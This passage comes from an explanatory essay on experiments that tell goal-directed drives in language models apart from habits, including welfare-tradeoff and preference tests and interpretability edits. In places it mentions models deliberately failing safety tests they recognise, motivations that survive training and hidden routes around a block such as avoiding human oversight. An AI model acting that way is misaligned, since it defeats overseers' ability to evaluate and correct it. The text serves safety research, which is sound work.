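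The reset tool always worked and using it had no downside, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would give up to use it or whether it would stop using a broken one. The model could also see its own gloomy replies, and may have used the tool because of them rather than because it felt despondent. A person troubleshooting a chatbot that had suddenly become despondent would probably press reset too. To test this, researchers could show an unsteered copy the same replies as if it had written them, and count how often it used the tool.

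Adding a fake reset tool would also help. If the model is trying to end the state, it should use a working tool once and not again unless the state returns, but it should try a fake one a few times before giving up or looking for something else.

### Persistence when the returns shrink

Psychologists also measure motivation with a progressive-ratio test, making each reward harder to earn than the last and noting when the subject stops. Everitt and colleagues, whose falling-tower task measured persistence after a setback, used a similar idea to test how hard models would work for accuracy.

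The model had to estimate the height of a simulated block, between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. It could measure the block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the height. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. For an 8-centimeter block, the standard error is 0.8 centimeters after one measurement and 0.57 after two, a reduction of about 0.23. The eleventh measurement reduces it by only about 0.01. When a model stops measuring should therefore indicate roughly how much it will do for a little more accuracy.

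Everitt and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the spring of 2025. Ranking the models by their median number of measurements gave nearly the same order as the main measure of goal-directedness, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But they also point out that a language model can get stuck in a loop when a task has it repeat the same output, and they admit that the test "doesn't distinguish between habitual and deliberate behavior." The weaker models sometimes got stuck this way, so Everitt and colleagues reported medians, which a few very long runs barely affect. The ranking was much less clear in the averages.

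A model that takes 90 measurements may be very conscientious or may be repeating "measure" because each of the last 20 lines contains "measure". Stopping early is ambiguous too. In a larger task that began with measuring five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them.

Changing how useful another measurement is would help show whether the model is measuring for accuracy or is stuck in a loop. The software could report in some runs that the ruler is exact, and in others that its error is 20 percent. A model that measures for accuracy should stop after one measurement when the ruler is exact and take more than usual when it isn't. A model in a loop should continue for about as long in both cases. Similarly, to find out why the sea model writes twelve sea pieces in a row, an observer should vary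 what the twelfth one achieves.

### Preferences and the size of the stakes

In free-choice conversations, a model picks its own subject. Anthropic has also used forced choices, which let researchers vary what each option offers. For its April evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated 3,600 tasks, presented them in pairs, and asked the model to complete whichever it preferred. Anthropic then gave each task an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players by their wins and losses.

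Building imaginary worlds and inventing languages ranked near the top of the model's preferred tasks. This was new in Anthropic's recent models and looked a little odd, so Anthropic varied the tasks. The model liked inventing new systems of music, mathematics or ecology just as much as inventing languages, but it liked the language task much less when Anthropic reduced it to making a simple vocabulary list. The model apparently preferred novelty and complexity rather than languages themselves, which counting its language choices alone would not have shown.

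This experiment is useful for the sea model too. If the model chooses a shipwreck story over a desert story, but a desert story over a list of harbors, drama may affect its choices more than the sea does. That wouldn't show a drive for drama, since a fixed tendency to pick the more elaborate description would give the same results.

The model's preferences were fairly stable when Anthropic reworded the question, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89 for most versions. When Anthropic asked which task seemed most helpful, the correlation with the ordinary ratings was only 0.48, so the model wasn't simply choosing whatever it judged most useful to people.

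Anthropic has also tested what its models would give up for welfare interventions, which are changes to their own circumstances, such as having a say in their training. In June, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 choose between these interventions and gains of various sizes in its helpfulness or harmlessness. Some interventions would affect only the copy of the model in that conversation, and others would affect every copy.

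When the alternative was preventing harm, Mythos 5's choices depended on how large the harm was. It chose a welfare intervention for all copies over preventing thousands of ruined days a year in 21 percent of cases, but almost never when the harm was greater. It was more willing to give up helpfulness. It chose an intervention over even the largest gain in helpfulness in 9 percent of cases when the intervention affected one copy and 24 percent when it affected all of them.

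A drive for better circumstances should weaken as the harm involved increases, so the fall from 21 percent to almost nothing is compatible with such a drive. But Anthropic trains its models directly to avoid harm, and that training would make nearly any other tendency give way when the harm is serious enough. The fall therefore reflects the strength of the models' tendency to avoid harm as much as the strength of the tendency under study.

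Wording could matter as much as stakes. When the alternative was a small gain, such as saving a user several hours, Mythos Preview chose the welfare intervention 59 percent of the time if the question was neutral. Given the same two options, it did so at least 83 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Anthropic's model welfare team. The model also chose only between descriptions and never gave anything up.

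In 73 percent of the responses where Mythos 5 chose a welfare intervention, it justified the choice by saying the intervention would benefit users. When Anthropic excluded every response with this reasoning, the rate at which the model chose to have input into its deployment fell from 74 to 7 percent. The rate at which it chose to learn whether its advice had helped users dropped from 65 percent to zero.

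These figures suggest that Mythos 5 mostly treated the changes as a means of helping users. But sorting responses by their stated reasons gives weaker evidence than an experiment, because a model may produce a reason to suit a choice it would have made anyway. Anthropic could instead devalue the outcome by offering the model the same say in deployment and telling it that this would make no difference to users. If the model stops choosing that option, it was probably choosing it to benefit users. If the model chooses it just as often, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

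### Combining price and result for the sea model

The sea model's observer can combine two of the changes, price and result. Before the model writes, the software tells it how many readers' letters will go unanswered if it writes about the sea, because an editor has to check the nautical terms. The software also says whether 1,000 people will read tonight's piece or nobody will, whatever its subject. The repeating model from the blocked-route test, which the company trained only to reproduce the theme, does the same task. With 200 runs in each group, the share of pieces about the sea might look like this:

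| Letters left unanswered | Sea model, 1,000 readers | Sea model, no readers | Repeating model, 1,000 readers | Repeating model, no readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 70% | 91% | 89% |
| 10 | 60% | 14% | 30% | 22% |
| 100 | 15% | 2% | 6% | 3% |

These numbers are invented. Both models write less about the sea when doing so means giving up more. The repeating model also writes somewhat less about it when nobody will read the piece. Neither decrease shows that the repeating model has a drive. The first happens because it has the same helpfulness training as the other model, and the second perhaps because ignoring letters to write an unread piece seems especially pointless.

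When writing a sea piece means giving up ten letters, the loss of readers lowers the sea model's share of sea pieces by 46 percentage points and the repeating model's by 8. The difference of 38 points, with a margin of error of about 12, would be good evidence that the sea model's sea pieces depend on their effect on readers.

With a penalty of 100 letters, the difference is only 10 points, because the sea model already writes so few sea pieces that losing readers can hardly reduce the number further. With no penalty, the difference is 20 points, because the model can keep writing about the sea out of habit without losing any letters. The observer should therefore try several penalties in a small pilot and choose one at which the model writes about the sea about half the time.

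As with the blocked-route test, a negative result would not rule out a drive only for text about the sea to exist.

### Imitating descriptions of habits and desires

A language model's training text includes many accounts of how people and animals behave when their efforts no longer get them what they want. Novelists describe writers who lose heart when nobody reads their work, and psychology textbooks describe rats that keep pressing levers for food they no longer want. If an experimenter tells the sea model that nobody will see its piece, it may continue the text the way such accounts usually go.

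Schulz and Scheuber consider this the most important alternative explanation for experiments that look for human psychological processes in language models. They reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies on text-trained models had ruled out this explanation with a test.

One proposed check is to ask other companies' models to predict a study's result. It was tried on a study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read accounts of traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers, which said they didn't know the study, predicted how a person's scores would change and got the direction and approximate size of both changes right. The original result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or was continuing the text as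 an informed reader would expect.

The sea observer could show two such models the notices about letters and readers and ask how often a writer who loves the sea would choose it as a subject in each case. If their answers are close to the sea model's figures, those figures are weaker evidence of a drive than they seemed. The figures aren't evidence against a drive either, because a model that had one would behave the same way.

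This method requires a prompt that the other models can read, but the sea theme comes from training. Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a "told copy" instead. The company would take a copy of the model from before it acquired the theme, put the sea pieces from the training data in its prompt, and run the same test. If the copy's results match the sea model's, reading the pieces is enough to produce the pattern. If they don't match, and the copy can use such examples in other tasks, the training added something.

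Imitation can also make a drive look like a habit. A model that has picked up the idea that it is an old sea dog who can't stop telling stories may keep telling them after everyone has left, because old sea dogs in books do that.

A model might imitate a lover of the sea so thoroughly that, even in situations no book describes, it finds new ways to interest readers in the sea. It would then have a state that pursues a goal and changes its methods. Even if we called it an imitation, the state would function as a drive for as long as it lasted. Imitation is a concern in simpler tests, where a familiar story is enough to produce the expected answer.

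Those tests are harder to pass by imitation if the prompt describes less. The model could write twenty pieces in one conversation, and after each one the software could show the number of readers among several other statistics, rather than a statement that nobody reads the sea pieces. Among the first ten pieces, those about the sea would get about 1,000 readers each. The last ten would get none, whatever their subject. The model would have to notice the change by itself, so the observer should also run the test on the instructed model, which has orders to get readers thinking about the sea, and confirm that it notices.

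## Weighing mixed results

Suppose the sea model switches to the sea shelf when the software rejects its sea pieces, but writes just as many sea pieces when nobody will read them. The first result favors a drive, and the second favors a fixed default. An observer can combine the two results with Bayes's rule after estimating how often each would occur under each hypothesis.

### Combining two tests

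The observer who considered only a drive and a fixed default was 11 percent confident of a drive after the forty pieces. These are assumed figures for the two tests:

| Result | If there is a drive | If there is a fixed default |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a different route when the usual one stops working | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Doesn't | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Writes fewer sea pieces when they achieve nothing | 0.6 | 0.15 |
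| Doesn't | 0.4 | 0.85 |

A probability of 11 percent means odds of 1:8. If the model takes the new route, the odds rise sevenfold to 7:8, or 47 percent. If it also responds to what its pieces achieve, they rise fourfold to 28:8, or 78 percent. If it fails to take the new route, the odds fall from 1:8 to 1:24, or 4 percent. The four combinations give these probabilities of a drive:

| | Responds to results | Doesn't respond |
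|---|---|---|
| Takes a new route | 78% | 29% |
| Doesn't take one | 14% | 2% |

The mixed result at the start of this section would raise the probability of a drive from 11 to 29 percent. The pass outweighs the failure because, under these figures, a model with a fixed default rarely takes a new route, while a model with a drive quite often ignores results.

The 0.1 is the share of models with a fixed default that pass the test, so running one model 200 times can't estimate it. The company could train twenty repeating models with different random seeds and count how many pass. If two did, 0.1 would be a reasonable estimate, but the 95 percent range would run from about 1 to 32 percent. Taking the new route would then leave the probability of a drive anywhere from 22 to 88 percent, depending on the true share.

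### Tests that share a cause

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if, under each hypothesis, passing the first test doesn't change the chance of passing the second. That is unlikely for the sea model, because both tests use notices about readers. A model without a drive could pass both by responding to such notices as a devoted writer in a novel would.

If 9,000 models write about the sea, 1,000 because of a drive and 8,000 because of a fixed default, then 700 with a drive and 800 with a default pass the first test. If the tests are independent, 420 and 120 of these also pass the second, which gives the 78 percent. But suppose the same imitation helps models with a default pass both tests, so that 60 percent of those that passed the first also pass the second, compared with 70 percent of those with a drive. Then 490 models with a drive and 480 with a default pass both, and the probability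 of a drive is only 51 percent. The second test's overall pass rates can still be 0.6 for models with a drive and 0.15 for those with a default.

The second ratio should compare how often models pass the second test after passing the first. If the second test only rewords the first, every model that passed the first will pass the second, and the probability stays at 47 percent.

Failures can also share a cause, since a model that overlooks the notices will fail both tests. The observer can reduce this overlap by making the tests as different as possible, for example by showing reader numbers in one and rejecting pieces in the other. It also helps that the company can count how many of the twenty repeating models pass both tests.

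### Failures with other explanations

The 0.3 probability that a drive fails to adapt is based on the assumption that the model has usually learned another way to reach its goal. If evening pieces are the only way it has learned to reach readers, a drive would fail to adapt about as often as a default, and a failure would leave the estimate at 11 percent instead of lowering it to 4 percent. To address this, the observer can teach the model to use the library shelves for an unrelated purpose, such as featuring cookbooks, and then repeat the test.

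A weak model may have information about a route and still be unable to follow it. In the maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, all of GPT-OSS-20B's steps were optimal on grids without walls, but only 67 percent were optimal on the most maze-like grids. The goal in the prompt was the same each time. An observer who judged motivation by the share of optimal steps would have concluded that the model was less motivated to reach the goal when there were more walls.

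A model can fail even when it has the information it needs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which the same model correctly reported a wall in one direction and walked into it anyway. The paper also estimates how much less value each action had than the best one available, given what the model seemed to believe. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. These figures are rough because the inferred preferences predicted only 45 percent of new actions, even when the model could reason first. Still, an observer should let the sea model reason before counting a failure as evidence against a drive.

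A model that recognizes the test may fail on purpose. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with misaligned goals could fail a safety test when failing helps it. If a model with a drive would take the new route only 30 percent of the time when it recognized the test, a failure would lower the probability of a drive only from 11 to 9 percent. The observer can make the rejection look like it came from ordinary publishing software, then repeat the test with a prompt that says it is a test. A large difference between the results would show that the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. No difference would be harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized both versions as tests.

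### Adaptation with other explanations

A model can also take a new route because it serves the prompt's goal. If the prompt asks the sea model to give readers a good evening, it may display the sea shelf only because the notice suggests that readers are missing a piece about the sea. To check, the observer can assign a piece about mountains and have the software reject it. If the model then displays the mountain shelf about as readily as it displayed the sea shelf, it is probably finishing whatever job it started.

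Habits can serve an end too. Someone may take the same train to work every day without thinking, but catch a bus when the train is canceled. Taking the train is a habit, and getting to work is the end it serves. Likewise, the sea model might write about the sea out of habit because this has usually pleased readers. If it learned that readers now wanted deserts and switched to them, the observer should report a habit of writing about the sea and, separately, a possible drive to please readers.

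### A trained default that resembles a value

The hardest case comes from the cultural-value experiments by Dierking and colleagues. Training could make a model default to either side of each of the six disagreements, even when the original model leaned the other way, and this default carried over to new topics and free-form answers. The researchers suggest that the effects arise "at the level of the underlying value itself."

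There is a good case for calling such a default a drive. If a colleague favored long-term rewards in decisions about money, health and gardening, we would call that a value and expect it to affect their choice of school. The trained models are predictable in much the same way. The dispositional theories of desire in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) require dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances, and a default that covers new topics and formats comes closer to meeting that requirement than forty evening pieces do.

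Training a choice can also change what a model represents as valuable. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes training 50 models to pick a particular word from a list of four or five. After training, that word scored highest on an internal measure of value in 36.2 percent of trials, up from 21 percent, which was close to chance. But a trained preference for a single word is a very clear case of a habit, so a rise in this measure can't show that a model has a drive.

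The new topics may also share a feature simpler than a value. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models generalize from a pattern of preferences to the deep value behind it or to a shallow preference, and every model tended toward the shallow preference. A model trained to defer to leaders might similarly have learned to choose the more polite option, which would carry over to new topics just as well. The benchmark is only suggestive here, because inferring a value from examples of choices is different from acquiring one in training.

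A system that pursues a goal needs to know what advances that goal. The models that could no longer tell which response expressed which side are therefore weaker candidates for having a value than the models that regained this ability through recognition training.

The most useful further test would use a case where the choice that sounds like the theme leads to a worse outcome. For example, an observer could ask a model trained to value future rewards whether a family should put spare money in a savings account or spend it now on repairing their roof. The prompt would explain that inflation will soon wipe out the savings, while the repair will prevent years of damage. A model pursuing future rewards should recommend the repair, while one with a habit of choosing whatever sounds like saving should recommend the account. The observer should also ask which option leaves the family better off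 in ten years, and put both questions to a copy from before the training, since an ordinary model would probably recommend the repair too. The result would favor a drive only if the trained model chose the better long-term option more often than that copy, in cases where the option sounds shortsighted and has some real drawback today.

Until someone runs such a test, "broad default" is a better name than "drive". Success on new topics shows how broad the tendency is, but a habit can also be very broad.

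### The argument that behavior leaves goals open

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticize a definition that says a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it optimizes for that goal. The standard example is a mouse that walks through a maze to some cheese.

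The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it would take the same walk in each case. An experimenter can separate two of these goals, for example by swapping in a different cheese, but a critic can always add another condition. Perhaps the mouse wants cheese only today, or only in this maze. The sea model's supposed goal has the same problem, since what looks like "get readers thinking about the sea" could be "get readers thinking about coasts" or "get readers to take more holidays".

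Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse looking for it can't do better than one wandering. With two mice, each may choose its path by guessing what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This could be a problem for anyone trying to infer two models' goals from their conversation.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit. Suppose two worlds produce the same records but call for different actions. Any procedure based only on the records must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. If a drive and a habit predict the same evening pieces, reading more of them won't show which one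 produced them.

But this proof covers only passive observation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains that data collected without interventions can't establish what a system will do under an intervention, though they can sometimes set useful bounds on it. Blocking a route is an intervention, so it can distinguish between hypotheses that the evening pieces can't tell apart.

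The observer still has to make some choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. For instance, the observer has to decide whether the sea model's notes from earlier evenings are part of the system or part of its surroundings. A drive stored in the notes would belong to the system only if the notes were counted as part of it.

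### Comparing named hypotheses

An observer can often make progress without finding the one true description of a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two kinds of explanation for the movements of a triangle in a simulated grid with walls and four colored balloons. A "device" chose each move from its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. An "agent" headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. They gave the two kinds equal initial probabilities and calculated how well each predicted the path:

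| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random | Device | 12 to 1 |

A simple turning rule predicted the path of the triangle that turned at walls far better than any of the four goals did, even though the triangle might seem to want to avoid walls. The trip to the balloon was slow, but it still counted as an agent's because reactions to nearby cells could not easily explain the path.

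The result depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The device hypothesis explained this path better when agents could have only one goal, but the agent hypothesis explained it far better once Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals. They also note that a purely reactive system can lead people to describe it in terms of goals. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a much simpler description of it than a list of its weights.

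This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard. The observer can claim that a drive to get readers thinking about the sea predicts the results better than a wide habit does, without claiming to have found the model's only possible goal. If a decision depends on whether the goal is the sea or coasts in general, the observer can add both hypotheses and run a test for which they predict different results. Otherwise, the question can stay open. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if users make the assumptions clear.

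*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that several sets of beliefs and goals may predict the same behavior, but some may still be distinguishable. It suggests studying models that take real actions, because those actions could contradict what the models say.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for an internal representation of the goal, change it, and see whether the model chooses different steps to reach it. Lindsey and colleagues (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) did this with rhymes. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found internal activity for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".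 This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding activity for a different word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

If the activity had only encouraged the model to write "rabbit", the edit should have affected the next word and little else. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that pattern in small open models. An edit at the line break made the added word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin calls this a limit on where the earlier finding applies, not a refutation.

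Part of the difference may come from where the models store the rhyme. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) edited 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In all of them, an edit at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme. Edits at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two sizes of Gemma. To check that the rest of the rhyming line also changed to suit the new rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the ending. It chose the new rhyme about as often as it had chosen the original rhyme for unedited lines.

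Model size may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, editing the rhyme changed the words before it more than random sampling alone did. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, it did not.

A plan for one line of verse is much shorter-lived than a drive, but game-playing networks offer longer-lasting examples. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes edits that made an agent form and carry out a worse plan. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes steering a network toward chosen squares by editing 11 internal channels that tracked the cheese in the maze. Moving the actual cheese steered the network more effectively than these edits did, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking it.

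Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Okcu and colleagues could predict from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity how settled its choice of action was. But a targeted edit at the same place produced the intended action only 3.6 percent of the time, the same rate as a random edit of the same size. Replacing all the activity there raised this to 20.8 percent at best. Arghal and colleagues likewise changed a model's actions only when they edited all layers at once. Adding a sentence to GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning that endorsed its second choice usually made it switch, even when it strongly favored its first. The failed edits don't rule out an internal goal, because the researchers may have edited the wrong place.

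For the sea model, researchers could look for activity that represents the sea as the subject to bring to readers, and replace it with the equivalent for mountains. They would then repeat the blocked-route test. If the edit only makes the model use the word "mountain" more, it has probably changed a habit of wording. If the model writes mountain pieces when the software accepts them and chooses the mountain shelf when the software doesn't, the edit has changed the model's goal, and its actions have changed to serve the new one. Researchers would also need to compare these results with the effects of random edits of the same strength.

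Rajcic and Søgaard have two objections to internal evidence. First, different systems can represent the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only a network's weights could not identify that network's task. This is a serious problem for a universal goal detector, but less so for an experiment that finds and edits a representation in one model. Second, a goal depends partly on the outside world. A mouse might find cheese while representing only something yellow. Researchers can't determine from an edit alone whether the sea model represents the sea or water in general, so they would also have to change the available subjects, perhaps by adding a shelf about lakes.

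### The costs of the two errors

Mistaking a habit for a drive can waste a lot of safety work. If OpenAI had treated its models' repeated mentions of goblins as a sign of a hidden goal, it might have spent months looking for a motive when it needed to remove a reward and filter its training data. Repeated false alarms could also make people ignore a real warning.

Dismissing a drive as a habit can be more dangerous. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to very different results after release, depending on what motivates it. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training might improve a model's test results without changing its motivations, which could then reappear in rare but critical situations. A developer who filtered out the sea pieces and stopped there might not notice the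 model using the newsletter instead. That would only be a nuisance if the theme were the sea, but it would be much worse if the theme were avoiding human oversight.

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how likely a drive is and how bad each kind of error would be. If missing a drive is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of a drive exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. The initial estimate of 11 percent is above that threshold, but the estimate of 4 percent after a failed blocked-route test is below it. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. A company might therefore start checking newsletter tips at 11 percent but wait for much stronger evidence before retraining the model.

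Mistaking a habit for a drive could lead a company concerned with model welfare to spend money satisfying a desire that doesn't exist. The opposite mistake could mean frustrating a real desire thousands of times a day. How much that matters depends partly on the theory of desire. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes theories that require only dispositions to act and think in certain ways from those that also require dispositions to have conscious experiences. Flexible pursuit of the sea would be good evidence of a desire under the first kind of theory, but it wouldn't show that the model has the dispositions to conscious experience that the second kind requires. Finding that the sea is a fixed default wouldn't settle whether the model has welfare either.

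A company can respond differently to the two risks. If the probability of a drive is 47 percent, it might monitor the sea model's other routes to readers for safety and leave the model's evenings free for the model's sake. Both measures are inexpensive.

### A form for reporting the verdict

Someone who reports a verdict should give a probability, the starting estimate and enough detail for others to disagree. Using the invented results for the sea model, the verdict might be: "A drive to get readers thinking about the sea is about as likely as not (51 percent, up from 11 percent, allowing for overlap between the tests)." The supporting details can fit in five rows:

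| Item | Entry for the sea model |
|---|---|
| Observation | The sea was the setting or main subject of 40 out of 40 evening pieces. |
| Sampling conditions | Model version and dates; default temperature; exact free-time prompt; whether the model could read its earlier pieces |
| Known source | None found so far. The company has not yet compared accepted and rejected stories in its preference data. |
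| Tests run | When the software rejected sea pieces, choices of the sea shelf rose by 30 points, compared with 6 in the repeating model. With ten letters at stake, losing all readers cut sea pieces by 46 points, compared with 8. Each group had 200 runs. |
| Alternatives left open | A broader end, such as interesting readers in travel; imitation of a sea lover; recognition of the tests |
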